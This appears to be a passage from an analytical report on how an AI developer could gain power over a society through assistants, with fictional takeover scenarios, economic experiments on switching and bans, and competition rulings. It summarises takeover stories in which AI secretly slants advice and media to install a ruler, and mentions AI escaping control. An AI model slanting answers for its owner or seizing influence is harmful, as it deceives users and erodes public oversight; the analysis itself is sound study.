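The evidence on advice is much thinner. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. This shows that a head of government can use AI assistants for advice, but not that their advice has changed a government decision.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of the American city of Cheyenne in 2024 with a chatbot built on ChatGPT as the real candidate. Hamilton (2025) reports in *Digital Domination* that OpenAI ended the experiment by blocking Miller's access. Hamilton accepts that this may have been reasonable, but points out that a company had decided what kind of candidate voters could consider. If a mayor relied on an assistant in the same way, its developer could disrupt the running of the city by closing one account.

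A more ordinary risk is that politicians keep the formal power to decide while AI systems do most of the work leading up to a decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Suppose a minister's aide asks for ways to tax data centres, and the assistant lists three but omits the one that would cost its developer most. The minister then chooses freely from a list that the developer has shaped. Officials can also get advice from colleagues, lobbyists and the opposition, so the omission matters most when all of these people have asked the same assistant.

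Voters influence government decisions only indirectly, and slanted chatbot answers would probably change the outcome only of close elections. Grok's owner changed the chatbot's political answers in 2025, but nobody seems to have measured whether this changed any votes.

### Three stories about control of a whole society

None of these cases comes near control of a society. Writers who want to explain how a company could gain that much control have had to use fiction.

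Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a fictional story about the Omega Team, a small group inside a company that secretly builds a powerful AI called Prometheus. The team makes money from online piecework and then from films and series that Prometheus creates. It launches free news channels, wins people's trust with good local reporting, and then uses that trust to calm international conflicts and promote lower taxes, smaller armies and open borders as a political programme. Friendly parties win one election after another. As governments shrink, companies the team controls take over much of their work, until the team effectively runs the world.

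80,000 Hours sets its story in the United States between 2029 and 2035. A company called Apex AI builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government fears China, so it puts all American AI development under a council, where Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president then tries to stop Apex from merging with its rival Paradox AI, but the council's economic models predict a collapse. When members of the public ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers argue that it serves the national interest. Most of these advisers run on Apex or Paradox models. The proposal fails, and three years later it is almost impossible to get an unbiased picture of what is happening.

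The third story is AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written by Kastner in October 2025. The CEO of a fictional company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that serve his personal interests, and the government has merged his American rivals into his project. By late 2028, all ambitious people take advice from the company's AI, but the CEO and his allies get better advice than anyone else. The AI also runs most social media feeds and promotes good news about him. An ally of the CEO becomes president, and the CEO holds the real power while Congress and the president keep their titles. The public first treats his dominance as a joke, then as a meme, and finally as a fact of life.

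| Condition | Omega Team | Apex AI | Kastner's CEO | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Assumed, through news and entertainment | Assumed, through personal AI advisers | Assumed, through AI advice and social media | Strong for search and social media, growing for assistants |
| Dependence | Partly assumed: people trust the channels, and later rely on the team's companies | Assumed | Assumed | Some, for certain skills and a minority of users |
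| Ability to steer | Assumed, even for basic political views | Assumed, for officials as well as the public | Assumed, up to a personality cult | Good for small choices and unfamiliar issues, weak for votes and lasting loyalty |
| Central direction | Assumed, by a secret team | Assumed, by the executives of two companies | Assumed, by one man | Good for fast changes, weaker for precise ones |
| Lack of exit | Assumed: viewers don't know who is behind the channels | Assumed: most advisers come from the same two companies | Assumed: no American rival is left | Little, because several developers compete |

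The Omega Team and Kastner's CEO both get far ahead of their competitors, and much of what happens later depends on that lead. Apex's rivals are only months behind, but it uses its early lead to win its seats on the council. AI Futures Project openly assumes a commanding lead and accepts that a takeover would be harder if several teams stayed close. So far, leads in AI have been short. The stories also assume that the AI reliably does what its owner wants, which today's developers can't guarantee.

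The AI Futures Project's team put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become a dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI systems don't seize power themselves. These figures are guesses and cover every method, including a military coup, so they don't show how likely it is that persuasion and public reliance alone would be enough.

Detail can make a story seem more probable, although each extra event makes it less so. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that every step in such a chain needs its own evidence, and that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself show that people have lost power for good. If each of the five conditions had a 60 percent chance of being met, given the ones before it, all five would be met with a probability of only

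0.6^5 ≈ 0.08.

Bales reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* about AI systems that seize power for themselves. The most radical outcomes require extremely strong assumptions, and the case for those assumptions is still speculative. A developer would need much less to block laws that would hurt it and collect a fee from every business that wants customers. This would fall far short of Kastner's story, but it is closer to what happened in Canada and in Google's search results.

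### Why unused power matters

A developer could hold such power for years without using it. Hamilton argues that its users would be dominated even then, and so less free. The definition of domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who requires that the stronger party be able to interfere at will and with impunity.

A developer can interfere with people's choices if changing its assistant's answers changes what they do. It can interfere at will if nobody else has to agree to the change. Impunity is harder to achieve. A developer that would lose half its users or face a ruinous fine for slanting answers doesn't have impunity, even if an employee could easily edit the assistant's instructions. Domination therefore grows as it becomes harder for users to leave and for courts to act.

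Unused power can affect people because they adapt to it in advance. One of Pettit's examples is a person who flatters a bad-tempered spouse to avoid an outburst that may never come. Suppose a regional newspaper gets 60 percent of its readers through one AI assistant, and the editor has a story about the developer's taxes. She cuts the harshest paragraph because she is afraid of losing those readers. Nobody at the developer asked her to, and the developer may never find out, so an investigation would find no interference.

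This explanation applies only to people who know about the power. Someone who has never wondered whether their assistant is biased won't adapt to that power, but they are still in a weak position because the quality of the advice they get depends on the goodwill of people they can't hold to account.

Not all power over others is domination. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power for their benefit, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. A developer might claim the same relationship with its users, who accept its terms and like the service. But users have no say in who runs the developer, while players can usually complain to the club about the coach.

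Hamilton doesn't think people are free just because they could stop using the service. They may have to give up a lot to leave when work and basic services depend on the same companies. Anyone who does leave must still live under the politicians and laws chosen by neighbours who stayed. Hamilton admits that television channels and newspapers may dominate people in the same way, which suggests the problem is a matter of degree and not unique to AI.

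Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject this view of freedom. They think, roughly, that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. By that standard, a developer with a long record of restraint and good reasons to continue takes away very little freedom. This seems right about any given day. Over ten years, though, a company may get a new owner, run out of money or receive an order from its government, and its users have no vote on any of these, just as Twitter's users had no vote on its sale to Elon Musk.

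### Governments that need people less

Governments listen to people partly because of elections. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments also listen because they need people to pay taxes, work, serve in the army and obey most laws without force. Even a dictator has to keep the police loyal. This need protects people when their votes count for little, and it is easy to overlook because every modern state has had it.

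The closest real parallel to how AI could weaken citizens' power over their government is a country that depends on oil revenue. The government can raise money without taxing its citizens much, so they have less to bargain with, and it can use the money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. If AI did most of the work in an economy, profits from AI could have the same effect.

Suppose a government collects €50 billion a year in taxes on wages and €2 billion from one AI developer. The developer's models then replace half of the paid work, and the developer pays the same tax on that work as the workers did. The government now gets €25 billion from wages and €27 billion from the developer. If the developer threatens to move abroad, the finance minister will listen to the developer at least as carefully as to all the remaining workers together.

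The people who work for a government also limit what it can do. A clerk can make an exception to a cruel rule, and a police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials who replace these people with AI will usually do so because it is cheaper or more consistent, and notice only later that nobody is left to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without a plot, because each ministry and company would only be responding to ordinary incentives.

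Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would help less than it seems to, because citizens would rely on the government for their living while the government would no longer need their taxes.

Some facts don't fit this theory well. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Norway has had decades of oil money and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. So governments may ignore people who are no longer economically useful mainly where elections are already weak. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections could stop giving voters real influence if voters and politicians can't follow what the government's AI systems are doing.

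Their argument also leaves open who would gain power. If ten developers split the work and the tax payments, no single developer could threaten the finance minister, although they could together. One developer would hold that power only if the others had dropped out or were too hard to switch to.

### Who would gain and who would lose

The few people who decide how the assistant behaves would gain the most. The developer's shareholders would also gain, as would businesses with good deals for being recommended. A clothing chain that the assistant always lists could grow quickly, but it would be in trouble if the developer raised the price of the listing or gave it to a competitor. Firms without a deal would have to advertise more or find customers who didn't ask an assistant.

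The press would first lose readers and might later lose its independence. Large publishers would suffer least, because they have the lawyers and famous names to negotiate licences. Small towns are at greater risk. In rural Canada, local outlets have largely disappeared from social media, according to Lavigne and colleagues, and few of them can afford to make the videos that now attract attention. When such an outlet stops publishing, residents may have no other way to learn about council plans, such as the sale of a park.

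An elected government could gain or lose, depending on its relationship with the developer. The developer's AI might explain a favoured government's policies well and give its mistakes little attention, as long as that government left the company alone. The government's opponents, and any later government that wanted to regulate the company, would be worse off. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government control over AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power instead.

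Countries without a leading developer would be in the weakest position. The company's home government can give it orders, but other governments may have to ask. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from two models. Hamilton describes how Facebook, an American company, had to decide whether to block posts that Myanmar's military was using to incite genocide against the Rohingya minority. The Rohingya had no way to hold the company to account. Even Canada, which is much richer and more stable than Myanmar, has had to consider how the United States would react to a Canadian law on Canadian newspapers.

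Ordinary users could be better off in many ways. They would have an excellent assistant, and in Kastner's story people enjoy peace, prosperity and new medicines. But users could no longer change the arrangement if it stopped suiting them. People who wanted something the developer opposed, such as a tax on its profits or a union at its data centres, would notice this loss earlier than most.

### What stands in the way

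Any developer is weak compared with a state determined to stop it. Governments have police, courts and the power to tax, and they can force a company to sell its business. Congress passed the TikTok law in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that President Trump then repeatedly postponed its enforcement, and that a sale went through only in January 2026. Trump had tried to force a sale in 2020 but criticised the bill in 2024. TikTok's popularity may have contributed to his change of position, but he had other possible reasons, such as not wanting to help Facebook.

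The law eventually worked, almost two years after the committee vote. A state's power over a company depends on its leaders' willingness to use it, and influence over voters and officials can change that willingness. The sceptics' case is strongest when a developer does something openly outrageous, because politicians then gain by punishing it. It is weaker if voters like the service and would blame the government for making it worse.

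Rich and powerful people also have a lot to lose from a dominant developer. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns even 1 percent of the world's income, so one that tried to control everything would start with far less wealth than its opponents. People in the industry have watched one another for signs of this ambition since the early days. AI Futures Project quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, warned Elon Musk against a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

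Elites would probably resist a sudden grab for power. A slow change is harder for them to oppose because each can do better by making a deal with the developer, though they may all later wish the others had refused. For example, a newspaper owner might sign a licence, a bank might connect its accounts to the assistant, and a party leader might accept help with a campaign.

Competing developers have the skill and the motive to expose a biased assistant. Grok's shift to the right became public within weeks, after journalists asked it the same questions under different instructions. But exposure may not be enough. A year after Meta removed news from its platforms in Canada, most Canadians didn't know, even though Meta had announced the removal and every newspaper in the country had a reason to complain about it. Competitors are also less likely to speak up about a bias that helps the whole industry,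 such as one against a tax on data centres.

The sceptics have a stronger case about persuasion itself. A developer that persuades 2 percent of its users can't choose which 2 percent, and it can't make a particular judge rule in its favour. The three stories depend on influence much closer to command. In Kastner's story the AI can make a population devoted to one man, and no experiment has produced an effect like that.

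A developer doesn't always need to direct individuals to gain power over a society. Elections and markets add up many small choices, so a slight push on everyone can decide the result. A developer can also put pressure on organisations without persuading anyone, by withdrawing a service or charging for visibility. A newspaper that loses two-fifths of its visitors from search has to cut costs whatever its editor believes. On present evidence, a developer could gain power more easily by making organisations depend on it than by persuading people.

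### Would one developer be safer than several?

Some of the dangers of AI come from competition, because companies racing one another have a reason to release a model before testing it properly. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single developer wouldn't face this pressure, which might reduce the risk of an AI that escapes human control. If only one organisation had the most dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons.

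This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks losing control of AI is the greater danger, but it is much stronger when applied to a world that already has one dominant developer than to how that world would come about. If companies believed that the winner would control everything, they would race harder and take bigger risks to avoid losing. 80,000 Hours adds that societies can reduce these risks in other ways, through regulation, international agreements and technical research, and that many measures guard against both dangers. For example, testing an AI's goals can reveal that it is pursuing its own aims or that somebody has trained it to serve theirs.

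80,000 Hours says it isn't clear whether concentrated power would increase or reduce the other risks overall. That would depend partly on how well the single developer behaved once competitors no longer threatened it. The developer could take more time over its safety tests, but it could also skip them, and its customers would have no alternative.

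## What happens when people or governments try to leave

Customers of a dominant developer could give up its service altogether, or their government could ban it. How much this would weaken the developer depends on how far the changes caused by relying on the service would reverse. Reliance changes people's habits of use, their skills and beliefs, and the institutions they work in. A person can stop using an assistant in an afternoon, but a hospital that has reorganised its wards around one can't stop that quickly. Researchers know a fair amount about how habits of use reverse, less about how beliefs and skills do, and almost nothing about institutions.

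### Paying people to leave Google

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, although anyone can switch to Microsoft's Bing for free. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a spring 2024 experiment that tested why so few people switch. The researchers recruited Americans who searched on desktop computers, 96 percent of them on Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension for two months. The analysis covers 1,461 people. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users among them to a control group, whose behaviour hardly changed, or to one of three offers.

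| Offer to Google users | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share near the end of the two months |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with instructions for setting it | No payment | 2.5% |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 73% | about 40% |
| $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then a choice between the two | 60% | 22% |

Asking Google users to choose a search engine made almost no difference, so most of them prefer Google, or at least think they do. Many prefer it only weakly, since offering $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31 percent. Others have a strong preference, since even $25 raised Bing's share only to 74 percent.

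After the 14 days, a third of the people who had switched kept Bing. In a later survey of those who kept it, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Some people had evidently stayed with Google because they had never tried the alternative, and two weeks was long enough to form a new habit.

The two-day offer shows the effect of inattention. Nobody reminded the people who accepted it to switch back, and after two months Bing still had 46 percent of their searches. When the researchers asked people why they had kept Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

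Allcott and colleagues fit a model to these results. In simplified form,

*share of people who use the rival* = (1 − *φ*) × *S*,

where *φ* is the share who never reconsider their default, and *S* is the share of everyone else who think the rival is better by enough to repay the trouble of switching. They estimate *φ* at 34 percent. So even if a rival became better for every single user (*S* = 1), a third of them would stay where they were. A scandal would probably get more people's attention than an ordinary week does, so this may be too pessimistic about a developer caught slanting its answers.

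The model also suggests that most of Google's lead is due to real preference. If people paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good Bing was, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent, but Google would keep about three-quarters of the market. A screen that asked people to choose a search engine when they installed their browser would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share, because people don't learn what Bing is like by choosing from a list.

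The extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page for some of the people who received $10 to use Bing for 14 days. These people rated Bing lower, but the researchers couldn't detect a fall in how much they used it. The estimated effect was 3.4 points, and the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9. A company may therefore be able to make its service noticeably worse before many people leave.

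Search engines are easy to leave. The estimated cost of switching was negligible, since a search engine holds little that its users would miss, whereas someone who has trained a personal agent for five years would lose a lot by leaving it. The participants also took online surveys for money, so they may be more willing than most people to change their habits for $10.

### What people believe after they leave

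Giving up a service may not undo its influence on people's beliefs. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users recruited before the US election. Researchers randomly assigned some people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest, the control group, to do so for one week. According to Northeastern University, the control group's short break helped rule out effects of the deactivation process itself.

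Allcott and colleagues found that the longer break had little or no effect on people's political views, their opinion of the opposing party or their beliefs about election fraud. People took less part in politics, and most of the drop was in online activity. Those who left Facebook knew less about general news, though they may also have believed less misinformation.

People who left Facebook for six weeks felt slightly better on average, even though their friends were still on it. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that the full six weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 52nd percentile. The effect for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations.

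Six weeks may be too short for political views to change, particularly just before an election, when people hear about politics everywhere. In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook did reduce polarisation. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that it also weakened the habit, as people were still using Facebook's phone app about 22 percent less several weeks after they were free to return. But the six-week result from 2020 fits the experiment on X, where people who turned off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. If a slanted assistant had shaped someone's opinion of a politician for years, deleting the app might not change that opinion.

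### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models. OpenAI responded to the complaints, and Italians got the service back at the end of the month.

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study what happens when programmers lose the tool. They compared activity in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) first reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two business days and then recovered.

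A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample of more than 36,000 people and came to a different conclusion. They found that experienced programmers did slightly less routine work during the ban. Less experienced ones became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose. The economists suggest that ChatGPT often gave beginners faulty code that they couldn't easily correct. *Beyond Code* (2025), which also studied the ban, estimates instead that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately afterwards.

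Italians also had ways around the ban. Many could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found some signs that they did. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, was still available. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had organised their work around it. Italy's experience is therefore weak evidence about what a ban would do now.

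### The retirement of GPT-4o

People can also lose a model without leaving the service. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. People protested on X with the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of the posts, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13 percent described relying on it, for example at work. One person who used it as a creative partner called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to OpenAI making the choice for them, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

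OpenAI retired GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. Since the first retirement, it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm the models were. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1 percent of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT weekly that month, it is about 900,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were in revolt again, but OpenAI went ahead.

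The protests continued after the retirement. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. By then users were demanding not only access to one model but also changes to how OpenAI manages model updates and retirements in general. Wu concludes that a newer version can be a technical successor without replacing the old one for the people who used it. Because the posts come from a protest hashtag, they reflect the views of the users who minded most.

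The first protest, against a change that took everyone by surprise, succeeded. By the second, OpenAI had moved nearly all its users to other models, so it had little to lose by refusing. ChatGPT's total audience kept growing. A developer can apparently take something away by first changing the default, then removing the old option once few people still choose it.

### Outages and days without AI

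Outages show some of what a sudden withdrawal would be like. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that four major AI apps had 6 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. On such a day, users report more than ten times as many problems with a service as usual. Using two assistants doesn't always help. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at once on 3 September 2026.

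Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, measured what people stop doing when AI fails. Wu compared the timing of 709 disruptions at 17 AI developers, each lasting 1 to 24 hours, with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. People write programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, which records the release of each new program and every trade.

On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its usual level. It was at 66 percent two days later and 123 percent three days later, though the rise could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15 percent below usual. Existing programs kept trading normally, so the traders depended on AI to build new programs but not to run the ones they already had.

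Some skills also survive an outage. Wu cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept their faster pace, presumably because they had learned from its suggestions. A student whose tutor supplies the answers may not have learned any comparable skill.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten heavy AI users in South Korea were asked to go without it for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study was over or accepted lower standards. One graduate student, for example, stopped polishing emails in English. Some hesitated to ask other people for help because they expected to be a nuisance. Participants also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. One said she wouldn't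 have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

Programmers can be reluctant to give up AI even for money. The research organisation METR (2026) paid experienced developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off. In its previous study, in early 2025, AI had made developers 19 percent slower, so reluctance to give up a tool isn't reliable evidence of how much it helps.

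### Brazil's ban and Nepal's

Governments have more experience of blocking social media than of blocking AI, and the results have differed widely. Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X on 30 August 2024. According to International IDEA's *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil* (2024), a judge had ordered the company to block users who were spreading misinformation linked to the January 2023 riot in the capital. Elon Musk called this censorship and refused. The company then closed its Brazilian office, which left nobody in the country legally responsible for it.

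Nepal's government went much further, ordering internet providers on 4 September 2025 to block 26 platforms that had failed to register with it. Young people were already angry about corruption and the wealth that politicians' children displayed online. On 8 September thousands of them protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and 19 people died when police opened fire. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day.

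| | Brazil, 2024 | Nepal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state blocked | X | 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X |
| Legal basis | Court orders under a 2014 internet law that binds foreign companies to Brazilian rules | A government order under a 2023 directive that required platforms to register |
| Duration | 39 days | About four days |
| Where users went | Rival networks such as Bluesky and Threads | VPNs, and platforms that had registered, such as TikTok |
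| Political result | X obeyed the court and paid its fines | The government gave in and fell |

*Musk's X to be reinstated in Brazil after complying with Supreme Court* (Sá Pessoa and Ortutay, 2024) puts the number of X users in Brazil at between 20 and 40 million, fewer than one in five of the country's 213 million people. The rest could ignore the dispute, and those who did use X had other networks to go to. The court could also put pressure on X through Musk's other business in the country. Interaksyon's *Musk's X gets OK to resume service in Brazil* reports that the court froze the accounts of Starlink, his satellite internet company, to cover X's fines. In late September X appointed a representative and said it had started blocking the disputed X accounts. PPC Land puts the fine at 28.6 million reais.

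In Nepal the government blocked most of the popular platforms at once, including the apps that many families used to call relatives working abroad. The ban didn't cause the anger about corruption, and two countries are too few to establish a rule. Still, a government that wanted to ban an assistant would be in Brazil's position if a minority used it and rivals were available, and closer to Nepal's if most of the population depended on it. A ban is therefore most likely to succeed early on, although that is also when a state has the least reason to impose one.

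Even a long ban may not move people to another platform permanently. Nigeria blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022. Many people bypassed the ban with VPNs, and most of those who joined Koo, an Indian rival, soon stopped using it. *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024) attributes this to the ban's unpopularity outside the president's circle of supporters.

It is harder to say how many Brazilians stayed away from X. *A Blue Start* (2025) found a jump in new Bluesky accounts, and in people following one another, when the Brazilian ban began. But *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) reports that only about 10 percent of Bluesky's registered users worldwide were active on an average day in December 2024. That figure isn't specific to Brazil, but it suggests that many people opened an account without moving to the new network.

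### Why leaving together is harder than leaving alone

A ban makes everyone leave on the same day, which individuals can't easily arrange for themselves. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described the difficulty with a model in which each person joins an action only once enough others have.

Suppose ten freelance translators use the same AI service and want to give it up. Each is afraid of losing clients to those who keep it, so each will leave only once a certain share of the ten has left. That share is zero for the first translator, 10 percent for the second, 20 percent for the third, and so on up to 90 percent for the tenth. The first translator leaves, which is enough for the second to leave, and then the third, until all ten have left.

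If the second translator were slightly more cautious and also waited for 20 percent to leave, the first translator would leave and nobody would follow, because nobody else will move when only 10 percent have left. The two groups have almost the same opinions, but everyone in the first group leaves, while nine out of ten in the second stay.

In general, if *x* is the share who have left so far and *F*(*x*) is the share of people willing to leave at that point, the share who have left at the next step is

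*x*(next) = *F*(*x*).

Departures stop when *F*(*x*) = *x*. In the second group, they stop at 10 percent. If someone persuaded the cautious translator to leave anyway, the share who had left would reach 20 percent, and all the others would follow one by one.

The problem is worse if all ten wait for half the group to leave first, because then nobody leaves, though everybody would if five went together. A conditional pledge could solve this, with each translator promising to leave on a certain date if at least four others sign. But they would first have to find out that the others were unhappy too, and people who use a service every day look content with it. The American students who would have paid for their whole campus to leave TikTok or Instagram had a similar problem.

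Many people, such as someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes, can stop using an assistant without waiting for anyone else. People have to wait for others when they compete with other users, or when their employer, bank or school expects them to have the service. These people could still escape one developer by switching to a rival assistant, if one exists.

### Changing the service from inside

Users who can't leave may be able to influence the service by coordinating the data they give it, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a group whose members all change their own data in the same way before a company trains a model on it. For example, freelancers could add the same unusual phrase to their CVs so that the platform's software learns to associate the phrase with an in-demand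 skill.

If the software learns perfectly from its data, the chance that the phrase has the intended effect is at least

1 − ((1 − *α*) / *α*) × *ξ*,

where *α* is the group's share of the training data and *ξ* is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the phrase. With *α* at 0.1 percent and *ξ* at one in 10,000, the chance is at least 1 − 999 × 0.0001, or about 90 percent. A tiny group can succeed because hardly anyone else uses the phrase, so the software has little other evidence about what it means. The researchers trained a language model more than two thousand times on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs, and the results closely matched the theory.

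Music fans could also work together to get a song recommended more often. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulated fans who put a song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data.

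It is much harder for users to damage a service by withholding their data. Allcott and colleagues estimate from Bing's internal records that giving Bing all of Google's search and click data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5 to only 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work more speculative, but if so much extra data helps so little, a boycott would have to be very large before the remaining users noticed a difference.

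These methods are also better at adding something small than at removing a bias. A group can teach a system a new association with a rare phrase, but how an assistant describes its own developer depends on far more text than any group controls. The developer also chooses which conversations to train on, and could filter out the group's contributions if it spotted them.

### Rebuilding what the service replaced

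Institutions would probably be the slowest to recover, though there is almost no direct evidence about them. Italy got ChatGPT back after four weeks and Brazil got X back after 39 days, so employers could wait. The outage study suggests that organisations could keep running for a while on what they had already built, but would struggle most with anything new. In Canada, Meta could put news back on Facebook in a day, but a local newspaper that had closed in the meantime would have to find money, reporters and readers again.

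How long an institution would need to return to working without AI depends largely on whether its staff still know how to do the work. Suppose that every year 5 percent of a profession retires and is replaced by people who have never worked without AI. If those who remain forget nothing, the share who can work unaided after *t* years is 0.95^*t*. After two years it is 90 percent, and a ban on AI would be an inconvenience. After twenty years it is 36 percent, and those people would have to do their own jobs while teaching everyone else.

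## Rules and designs that keep alternatives open

A ban on an assistant does more damage the longer a society has relied on it, so most proposed remedies are meant to take effect earlier, while users still have alternatives. Some would limit how a developer reaches people, others would make it easier for users to leave, and others would restrict what the developer can do with its influence. A remedy that weakens one developer can also strengthen another, as the European Union's order about WhatsApp probably did.

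### Google's default deals

In 2024 an American court found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default. The government then asked the judge, Amit Mehta, to ban these payments and make Google sell its browser, Chrome. In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests. Google can keep paying to be the default, but its contracts can't be exclusive, whether they cover search, Chrome or Gemini. A phone maker that Google pays can therefore also agree with OpenAI to install ChatGPT. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

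Mehta allowed the payments partly because other companies rely on them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gets most of its income from Google. A complete ban might have helped competing search engines but ruined Mozilla, whose browser competes with Google's.

The ruling stops a developer from buying every entry point on a phone. It does little about a developer that already owns one, since Google may still favour Gemini in its own products. It probably won't change many habits either, because the Bing experiment suggests that a third of people never reconsider their default. The ruling could matter more for personal agents, as most people haven't chosen one yet.

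### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Companies use the WhatsApp for Business API, a connection to the messaging app, mainly to answer customers. OpenAI, Perplexity and smaller developers used it to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way.

On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its rules to ban general-purpose assistants from the connection from 15 January 2026, but let its own assistant, Meta AI, stay. The competition authorities in Italy and Brazil acted first and won exemptions for users in their countries. The European Commission opened its investigation in December, and on 9 February it formally told Meta of its preliminary view that the ban broke competition law.

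Meta let its rivals back in on 4 March, but for a fee. The Commission thought the fee was so high that it had the same effect as the ban, and in April it said it intended to order Meta to restore access. In May Meta offered a month of free access (Clubic, *ChatGPT est de retour sur WhatsApp*, 2026). On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that rivals had before October (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeyed, it could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

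ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, but only in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, reports that Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August.

The Commission issued the order just under eight months after Meta changed its rules, which is fast for a competition case. Kirkwood cites a study that found that such investigations last almost four years on average, and a case about Google's shopping service lasted from 2010 to 2024. The Commission was quicker this time because it used interim measures, which are temporary orders it can issue before proving its case if there is initial evidence that a company has broken the law and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera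 on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market might otherwise tip before the investigation was over. The order can last until June 2029.

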